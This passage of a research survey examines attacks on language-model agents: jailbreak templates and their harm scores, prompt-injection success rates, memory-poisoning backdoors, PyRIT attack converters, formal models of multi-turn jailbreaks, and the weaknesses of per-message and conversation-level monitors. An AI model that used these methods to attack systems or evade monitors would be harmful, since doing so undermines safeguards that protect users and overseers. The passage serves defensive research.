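Injections also transfer between models, mostly from more resistant models to weaker ones. Dziemian and colleagues replayed a sample of successful injections on every model. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. Those that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5. As with PAIR, though, attackers could use the target's responses when searching for these injections.

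The case for string functions is even stronger when the user is the attacker. In *AgentHarm*, Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024) wrote 110 malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud and harassment, and varied them to make 440. Each task requires two to eight tools, all simulated. The harm score gives partial credit and depends mainly on whether the agent made the right tool calls with the right settings. A language model judges only narrow points, such as whether an email is about the right subject.

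Andriushchenko and colleagues made small changes to a jailbreak template from earlier work on chatbots, such as mentioning the format of tool calls. They developed it mainly on a single task, used it on every model and allowed one attempt.

| Model | Harm score, plain request | Harm score, template | Refusals, plain request | Refusals, template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.4% | 72.7% | 48.9% | 13.6% |
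| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.5% | 68.7% | 85.2% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.7% | 56.1% | 78.4% | 3.5% |

The template did not make the agents less competent. On the tasks it did not refuse, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9%, almost the same as the 82% it scored on harmless versions of the tasks.

The user sends only one message, and the agent works out the remaining steps with its tools. The attack is therefore a string function in h4rm3l's sense, even though it results in a series of actions. h4rm3l would need a new judge to score it but no new primitive. Some models rarely refused even without a jailbreak. Mistral Large 2, for example, refused 1.1% of the plain requests and had a harm score of 82.2%.

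Newer models resist more of these attacks. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that fixed disguises almost never worked on either model, and that most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapt to the model's replies. The study did not test agents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 does include agent tests. The two are versions of one model with different safeguards. Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of malicious requests in a coding tool and 85.7% of malicious tasks on a simulated computer. These tasks differ from AgentHarm's, so the rates don't measure progress since 2024.

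### Results for recent agents

In AgentDojo's original tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack. The weakest, Command R+, solved 25% of the user tasks without an attack, and injections succeeded on it about 1% of the time. GPT-4o solved 69%, and injections succeeded 47.7% of the time. A weak agent may try to follow an injected instruction but fail to carry it out. Claude 3 Opus was one exception to the trend, solving 67% of the tasks but following only 11% of the injections.

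That pattern has since faded. Across the 13 models in Dziemian and colleagues' competition, more capable models were slightly harder to attack, but the relationship was weak and could be due to chance. In total, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers took part in the study, as did the British and American government institutes. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (part of NIST, the US standards agency), helped analyse the data.

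These rates could overstate the risk because attackers saw the whole conversation in advance and knew which action they had to cause, which real attackers seldom do. They could also understate it because they count every attempt, including drafts that participants never submitted to the judges. With repeated attempts, attackers did much better than the 0.5% rate suggests. Participants beat Claude Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Based on the centre's own tests of agent hijacking, NIST advises adapting attacks to each new system and measuring success over repeated attempts.

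Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition, also reruns saved attacks against newer models. Its current benchmark has 1,804 attacks that transferred well between models. Anthropic's card gives the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
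| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Such figures depend on which attacks are tested. According to The Decoder, the July rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5 and 2.8% for Fable 5. Both rates had more than doubled by September, after the benchmark gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks. The test conditions had also changed, because a safety filter could now hand some requests to an older model.

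The saved attacks can't adapt to a new model, so a low score mainly shows that attacks that fooled earlier models no longer work. Anthropic reports that models usually do worse on the benchmark if they were targets in the competitions, because participants had tailored attacks to them. Someone attacking Fable 5.1 directly might therefore succeed more often than the table suggests.

How well an agent resists attacks can depend as much on the setting as on the model. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6, which resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. With the safeguards, that last rate was 57.1%. By July, Opus 5 had resisted every attack in 129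 browser scenarios.

Cross (2026) reports OpenAI's results in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. GPT-6 Sol was 99.99% robust to direct injections, which come in the user's own messages, and 97.13% robust to indirect ones, though the two tests may not be equally hard.

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of longer office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor works in AI security and has a commercial interest in such findings, but its result is consistent with the general pattern, in which developers have made successful injections rare on their best models without eliminating them. Even a 0.1% success rate means an agent would follow about one in a thousand hostile texts it reads.

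### Memory between sessions

Some agents keep notes from one session to the next, such as a user's preferences. Greshake and colleagues warned in 2023 that an injection could persist if the agent copied it into this memory. The text would then return to the model's input in later sessions, even after the original email or web page was gone. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) lists poisoned memory among four attacks on agents that separate research teams demonstrated within ten days in July 2026.

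The formula can include memory as part of the environment's state. The state at the end of one session is then the starting point for the next:

(r₁, s₁) = Agent(u₁, s)  
(r₂, s₂) = Agent(u₂, s₁)

After the first session, a judge might find an honest summary, a dry flower bed and one new note in the agent's memory. The tap might not come on until the second session, or the tenth. A monitor that checks each session separately could miss the connection, as it could when requests are split across conversations.

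The attacker's program can still be stateless, because it writes one text, once, and the agent's memory holds any state the attack needs after that. *Stateful Agent Backdoors* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks whose progress is stored in memory over several sessions. It describes them as Mealy machines, a notation for systems whose next step depends on a stored state as well as new input. The main attack ran to completion in 72% to 95% of trials on four open models, but the researchers had trained those models to behave this way, so the figures don't show what a planted text could do to an ordinary agent.

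### The attacker's choices and the victim's circumstances

One could object that a language for writing attacks doesn't need to describe the target. h4rm3l doesn't describe the target's weights, and nobody considers that a gap. The user's task and the agent's permissions and memory are also facts about the target, so they belong in a test environment such as AgentDojo, where a researcher can insert a h4rm3l program without changing the language.

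The objection is right about those facts, but it doesn't cover the attacker's own decisions. The attacker chooses whether to send an email or edit a web page, whose name to put on it and when to send it. An attack in AgentDojo accordingly has the type

A: U × Σ* → (P → Σ*)

where U is the set of user tasks and P is the set of places open to the attacker. It takes a task and a goal, and returns a text for each place it uses. If there is only one place and the attack ignores the user's task, this reduces to a string function with an address attached.

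A h4rm3l program could write the address into its output, but other software would have to deliver that output, as with messages joined by separators. Otherwise, the target would receive it as a message from its user, and the attack would not be an indirect injection.

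## Attack languages and defences that keep state

A string function needs other software around it when an attack has to put text in a particular place, wait for a reply or choose its next step. Microsoft's testing toolkit PyRIT is a working example of how engineers divide these jobs.

### Converters and attacks in PyRIT

PyRIT calls its transformations converters. Microsoft's documentation page *Converters* lists 82 of them; 63 turn text into text, and the rest work with images, audio, video or documents. Given the harmless prompt "tell me how to cut down a tree", one converter shifts every letter 13 places and returns "gryy zr ubj gb phg qbja n gerr". Another keeps only the first letter of each word.

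PyRIT's converters can be chained like h4rm3l's primitives, and some call a helper model. In one example, a model rewords the question and a second converter puts dashes between the letters. In the opposite order, the model would have to reword a string of letters and dashes. PyRIT has response converters too, which do the same job as Huang's inverses. One pair of converters translates a question into French and the reply back into English.

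According to Microsoft's *pyrit.prompt_converter.PromptConverter*, a converter's main method takes a prompt and a label for the prompt's format. The method has no argument for the transcript, so a text-to-text converter is a string function.

In PyRIT, a separate component called an attack runs the conversation. According to Microsoft's reference for that component, it holds fixed inputs, such as the goal, and a record of progress that changes as the attack runs. A conversation manager looks up earlier messages, and a scorer evaluates the result of the last one. The "target" need not be a language model. For indirect injection, it can be a storage account that a second target reads later, a delivery step that h4rm3l lacks.

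The attack component can pass each message through converters before sending it. If π is an attack policy and f is a chain of converters, the component sends f(π(x, h)), where x is the request and h is the transcript. String functions are therefore still useful as parts of attacks that they can't express alone.

### Five modules and a general loop

PyRIT is a toolkit, and its attack component can contain any code. Researchers who want to compare attacks need a more uniform description. MT-JailBench, whose results came up earlier, divides a multi-turn attack into five modules:

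- The judge scores each reply.
- The strategy sets the overall plan, such as a persona or a sequence of topics.
- Message generation turns the plan into actual messages, either before the conversation or during it.
- Refinement rewords a message that failed.
- Flow control decides whether to continue, retry, go back or stop.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues use these modules to show where two attacks differ. Crescendo and ActorBreaker, for example, both use a five-point judge, reword messages in response to the target's reply, and base their flow control on refusals. They differ in when they write their messages and in their strategy, which is fixed in Crescendo and generated anew in ActorBreaker. The modules can also describe a h4rm3l program, as a generator that writes one message and a flow control that then ends the attack.

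The modules describe an attacker with one conversation open at a time. The *SoK* survey by Li, Wulianghai and colleagues gives a loop that also covers several conversations at once. In slightly simplified notation, round t runs as follows:

σₜ ~ μ(σₜ₋₁, Hₜ₋₁, Sₜ₋₁)  
mₖ,ₜ ~ π(x, hₖ,ₜ₋₁, σₜ, Sₜ₋₁)  
rₖ,ₜ ~ V(mₖ,ₜ, hₖ,ₜ₋₁)  
Sₜ = Φ(Sₜ₋₁, Hₜ)  
oₜ = Ω(Hₜ)

The sign ~ means "drawn at random from". The attacker updates the strategy σ, then writes a message m for each conversation k. The target V replies with r. The attacker updates S, a memory shared between the conversations. Ω extracts a result o for the judge from H, the set of all transcripts. The attack succeeds if the judge's score for o reaches a fixed threshold within the allowed number of rounds.

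The loop describes an ordinary multi-turn attack if there is one conversation and Ω returns the latest reply. If the conversations are separate and Ω joins their answers, it describes a mosaic attack. The loop doesn't include attackers who plant text in a web page, because the survey covers only attackers who use the target's own conversation interface.

The loop rules out very little because its functions can be almost anything. It also leaves room for disagreement about how to describe a given attack. Two reviewers sorted 45 published methods by the parts of the loop each method depends on, and agreed on 40. They mostly disagreed about whether an attack updated its strategy during the conversation or only beforehand, and about whether several branches were coordinated.

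### Machines with a finite number of states

A finite state machine is much more restrictive. It is always in one of a limited number of states, and each input moves it to a next state. Ying, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Augmented Conversation for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models*, use one to organise an attack. Their machine has the standard five parts:

(S, Σ, δ, s₀, F)

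S is the set of conversation states, and Σ is the set of possible inputs, here whole messages rather than letters. The function δ takes a state and a message and returns the next state. The conversation starts in s₀ and ends in one of the two states in F, success or failure. There are four rules:

1. If the attempt succeeds, move to the success state.
2. If it fails but the target goes along with the message, move from state sᵢ to sᵢ₊₁.
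3. If the target also rejects the message, stay in sᵢ.
4. If the conversation passes its turn limit, three by default, move to the failure state.

The rules don't quite fit the definition. A function δ of state and message must always give the same next state for the same state and message, but under the rules the next state also depends on the target's reply, which can vary. Either the reply has to be part of the input, or δ has to be probabilistic. The state number i doesn't record what the target wrote, so Ying and colleagues also give the conversation to the model that writes the messages.

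A Mealy machine deals with the first problem neatly. It is a finite state machine that also produces an output at every step, and the output depends on both the current state and the input. Dai and colleagues, who trained models to carry out attacks that keep their progress in an agent's memory, write the rule as

(s, σ) ↦ (δ(s, σ), λ(s, σ))

where σ is now the input, δ gives the next state and λ gives the output. For an attacker in a conversation, the input is the target's latest reply and the output is the next message.

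A Mealy machine can model a harmless two-step dialogue in which a gardener wants an assistant to water the basil only if the soil is dry.

| State | Latest reply | Message sent | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Anything, or nothing | "Is the basil's soil dry?" | Asked |
| Asked | "Yes" | "Water the basil today." | Done |
| Asked | "No" | "Leave the basil until tomorrow." | Done |

The reply "yes" leads to the watering message only in the state Asked. A fixed sequence of messages is a Mealy machine whose state counts the messages sent and whose output ignores the replies. An attack policy can use every word of the transcript, but a Mealy machine can use only what its states record, so it needs more states to store more information. One of Dai and colleagues' programs waits until three conditions have been met, in any order. It uses one binary digit per condition to record whether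 it has been met, which takes 2³ = 8 states.

(A cooperative assistant could also handle "Water the basil today if its soil is dry" in one message. Being able to write a dialogue as a machine doesn't show that the dialogue was necessary.)

### Choosing the best next step

A Markov decision process describes the situation in which a conversation takes place, rather than one way of conducting it as a Mealy machine does, so one can use it to calculate the best way to act. The process consists of states, the actions available in each state, the probabilities of reaching each next state, and rewards. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to include anything from the past that matters.

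To turn the gardening dialogue into a decision process, suppose the soil is dry 60% of the time. The reward is 1 for watering dry soil, −1 for watering wet soil, 0 for leaving the plant alone, and −0.1 for asking a question.

| State | Action | Next state | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Water | Done | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 |
| Start | Ask | Dry (60%) or wet (40%) | −0.1 |
| Dry | Water | Done | 1 |
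| Wet | Leave | Done | 0 |

Watering at once is worth 0.2 on average. Asking first is worth −0.1 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.5, so the reply adds 0.3 even after the 0.1 deducted for asking. In this notation, the value of reading a reply can be calculated if the probabilities are known, but nobody knows them for real chatbots.

*Reject, Remember, Retry* (Novikova, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a multi-turn attack as a Markov decision process. The state is a short summary of the conversation, which a language model rewrites after every attempt. The attacker can either send a new message or reject the last exchange, which deletes it from the history the target receives. Deletions are therefore ordinary actions here, whereas Crescendomation's deletions did not fit the definition of an attack policy. The reward comes from an evaluator model, which outputs a risk score from 0 to 100 for each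 reply, a verdict on whether the attack has succeeded, and an explanation.

After a rejection, the target no longer has the failed exchange, but the attacker still has a summary of what went wrong. Novikova and colleagues call this asymmetric memory.

They acknowledge that the mathematics is approximate in places. The true state would include the target's hidden tendency to refuse, which the attacker never observes, and a short summary may omit something that matters later. To test the summary, they gave the attacker the full conversation and the reasons for past rejections instead. Its success rate over five runs was 48.3%, compared with 51.1% with the summary, so the summary seems to lose little.

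The reward is a weaker part of the model. If it measured progress, turns with higher scores should lead to success more often. On HarmBench, a turn that led to later success outscored one that didn't only 59% to 70% of the time, where 50% is chance, and on the other benchmark the scores were close to useless. They mainly reflected whether the target had begun to engage with the task.

### What the added state costs

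Adding state greatly increases the number of possible attacks. Suppose an attacker can choose from ten messages and distinguish three kinds of reply. There are ten single-message attacks and 10³ = 1,000 fixed sequences of three messages. A three-message policy must specify an opening message, a second message for each of the three replies and a third for each of the nine pairs of replies. That makes 13 choices with ten options each, so there are 10¹³, or ten trillion, policies.

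Limiting the memory reduces the count. A Mealy machine with two states assigns one of ten messages and one of two next states to each of the six combinations of state and reply. Including the choice of opening message, there are 10 × 20⁶ = 640 million such machines, which is far fewer than ten trillion but still many more than ten.

Testing each candidate also takes more model calls. h4rm3l's search could score a program with five calls to the target. Novikova and colleagues allowed 20 calls per run and up to five runs, so a single request could take 100 calls. About half of the attempts ended in rejection, and between 68% and 94% of the multi-turn runs, depending on the target, used up all their retries. The adaptive attacks described in Microsoft's *Multi-Turn Attacks* also need a second model, which works best without content moderation because it may otherwise refuse to write the messages.

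MT-JailBench found that results then depend on how much the attacker was allowed to search. Novikova and colleagues recommend that papers report the query budget, the rules for deleting exchanges and the choice of evaluator.

Replaying an attack is harder too. A researcher can save the output of a string function and send the same text to next year's model, but a saved conversation contains answers to replies that the new model may never give. Even the same model can take a different path, because commercial services don't guarantee identical output when a user fixes the random seed. If each reply has a 90% chance of being similar enough to lead to the same next message, a path through five replies repeats 59% of the time. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues describe the same trade-off in their survey. Attacks with a fixed schedule use fewer resources and are reproducible but can't recover when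 the target resists, while adaptive attacks use more resources and vary more.

### The same blind spot in a filter

A filter that judges each message separately has the same limitation as a string-transformation language, because neither has access to the conversation. Suppose the owner of a gardening assistant forbids watering the cactus but lets anyone ask about any plant. The filter should allow these two conversations:

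- "Tell me about the basil." "Water it today."
- "Tell me about the cactus." "Thank you."

It should block this one:

- "Tell me about the cactus." "Water it today."

A filter that judges each message separately cannot allow the first two conversations and block the third, however well it is trained, because both messages in the third also appear in the first two. The filter needs to store which plant the user last mentioned, or to read the assistant's replies.

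Li, Wulianghai and colleagues distinguish monitors that inspect a single turn, a whole session or several linked sessions, the last of which were mentioned earlier with mosaic prompts. They argue that how an attacker spreads out a harmful goal determines how much a monitor must read to detect it. Reading more text doesn't guarantee that a monitor will do better.

### Adding earlier messages to a detector

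One detector did worse. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) adapted GradSafe, an earlier detector for single prompts. GradSafe adds the reply "Sure" to a prompt and calculates a gradient, which describes how the model's weights would have to change to make that reply more likely. These gradients tend to point in a similar direction for unsafe prompts, so the detector scores a new prompt by how closely its gradient matches that direction. The defender needs access to the weights to calculate the gradient.

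To handle conversations, Sheta and colleagues used the detector to score the user's messages in overlapping groups of a fixed size and kept the highest score. The group size can range from a single message to all the user's messages joined into one text. They tested this method on the human attacks in MHJ and on 2,000 real chatbot conversations from the WildChat collection, matched to the attacks in length. They also ran Crescendo against Llama 3.1 8B and used the 149 attacks that succeeded.

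The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 is again no better than guessing.

| User messages scored together | MHJ, Llama 3.1 8B | Crescendo, Llama 3.1 8B | MHJ, Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| 7 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| All | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

On Llama, adding context made detection steadily worse. Sheta and colleagues think that harmless messages dilute the signal from the harmful one. On Qwen, detection was slightly better with the full history, but close to chance in every setting. Values below 0.5 for Crescendo mean that the detector scored successful attacks as safer than ordinary conversations.

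These results are weak evidence against using the conversation for detection, because the detector never received the target's replies. By joining all the user's messages, the defender repeats the flattening described earlier. In Crescendo, the user's messages stay polite and general while most of the harmful content appears in the replies, so this detector lacked the most useful part of the conversation.

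The choice of harmless conversations mattered even more than the amount of context. The three-message version had an AUC of 0.98 when the harmless set was 183 conversations written by a language model on topics such as cooking and travel. The threshold that worked best there wrongly flagged 8.7% of them, but it flagged 90.9% of the WildChat conversations. The increase is not all due to realism, because the artificial conversations were also much shorter, and each extra group of messages gives a harmless conversation another chance to cross the threshold. Some of the WildChat conversations also contained jailbreak templates, which Sheta and colleagues deliberately left in.

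A threshold set on WildChat is more useful, but still not good enough. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the single-message version caught 50.8% of the MHJ attacks, and the full-history version caught 32.0%. If ten conversations in a thousand were attacks, the single-message version would catch about five of them and raise 99 false alarms.

### A stopping rule with a guarantee

*Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) leaves the choice of detector open and focuses on where to set the threshold. The system updates a safety score after each exchange and ends the conversation once the score falls to the threshold or below. In the main version, it checks the target's new reply before the user sees it, so it can withhold the reply.

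To set the threshold, the developer collects n attack conversations and marks where each first produced an unsafe reply. The developer then picks the least strict threshold that would have stopped at least (n + 1)γ of them in time, where γ is the desired success rate. With 60 conversations and γ = 0.9, that means 61 × 0.9 = 54.9, so at least 55 of the 60. The guarantee is that

P(the next attack is stopped in time) ≥ γ

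The guarantee holds for any score function chosen independently of those conversations, even a useless one, because the rule can always meet it by stopping every conversation. A poor score causes false refusals. The sample size also limits γ. With 60 attacks, γ = 0.99 would require stopping 60.39 of them, which is impossible, so the rule would end every conversation at the start.

The important assumption is exchangeability, which means that the new attack and the collected ones were equally likely to have come in any order. Drawing them all at random from the same pool of attackers would satisfy it. The messages within a conversation need not be exchangeable, so attackers may adapt during one. But someone who invents a new technique, or studies the filter and works around it, is no longer a random draw from the old pool. When Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem tested attack strategies that were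 missing from the calibration set, the guaranteed rate held in most cases but not all.

The guarantee also applies to one conversation at a time. With γ = 0.9, up to 10% of attacks may get through. If ten attempts each had an independent 10% chance of success, at least one would succeed 65% of the time.

The experiments took one score from an existing safety classifier. Another score measured how far the latest reply was from its five nearest neighbours in a collection of harmless exchanges. The table gives the share of attacks that still succeeded when each system refused 5% of harmless conversations. The human attacks are MHJ messages with new replies from Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with harmless WildChat conversations. Language models wrote both sides of the other attacks. "Compliant" means the researchers had instructed the target to put compliance ahead of safety.

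| Attacks | Llama Guard 3, latest exchange | Llama Guard 3, with history | Best single classifier | Conf-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 40.7% | 37.2% | 31.4% | 19.8% |
| Human, compliant target | 68.5% | 69.7% | 56.2% | 47.2% |
| Gemini | 22.6% | 60.6% | 9.6% | 10.1% |
| Gemini, compliant target | 47.6% | 73.1% | 13.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT | 22.1% | 42.8% | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| GPT, compliant target | 28.4% | 59.1% | 3.8% | 3.4% |

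Conf-Guard's clearest gains are on human attacks, which are also still the hardest to stop. Its figures are for the combination of classifier and stopping rule that did best on separate data, so they show what a careful developer could achieve by trying many combinations.

The refusal rate here also depended on the choice of harmless conversations. GPT-4.1, used as a filter with its own yes-or-no verdicts, refused none of the artificial ones but about 13% of those from WildChat.

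Conf-Guard's formula lets the score depend on the entire conversation, but the scores in these tests made little use of the history. The distance score uses only the latest reply, as do most of the classifiers. Giving Llama Guard 3 the history made it worse on five of the six sets, though this was a small, one-billion-parameter version, and a stronger model might use the history better. Most of the successful versions therefore scored one exchange at a time. They could still catch many multi-turn attacks because a harmful reply is often recognisable on its own, even when the message before it was only "Water it today."

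Waiting for the reply uses computing time, and an agent may already have acted by then. Novikova and colleagues suggest instead that the service keep its own record of refused or deleted exchanges, or a short summary of them, and make it available to the model or a monitor. An attacker could then no longer hide a refusal by deleting it and trying again. They haven't tested this defence, and a short summary can leave out information the defender needs, just as it can for an attacker. If the gardening filter stores only the last plant mentioned, a user can ask about the cactus, then about the basil, and then say, "Water the first one," and the filter won't know that this means the cactus.
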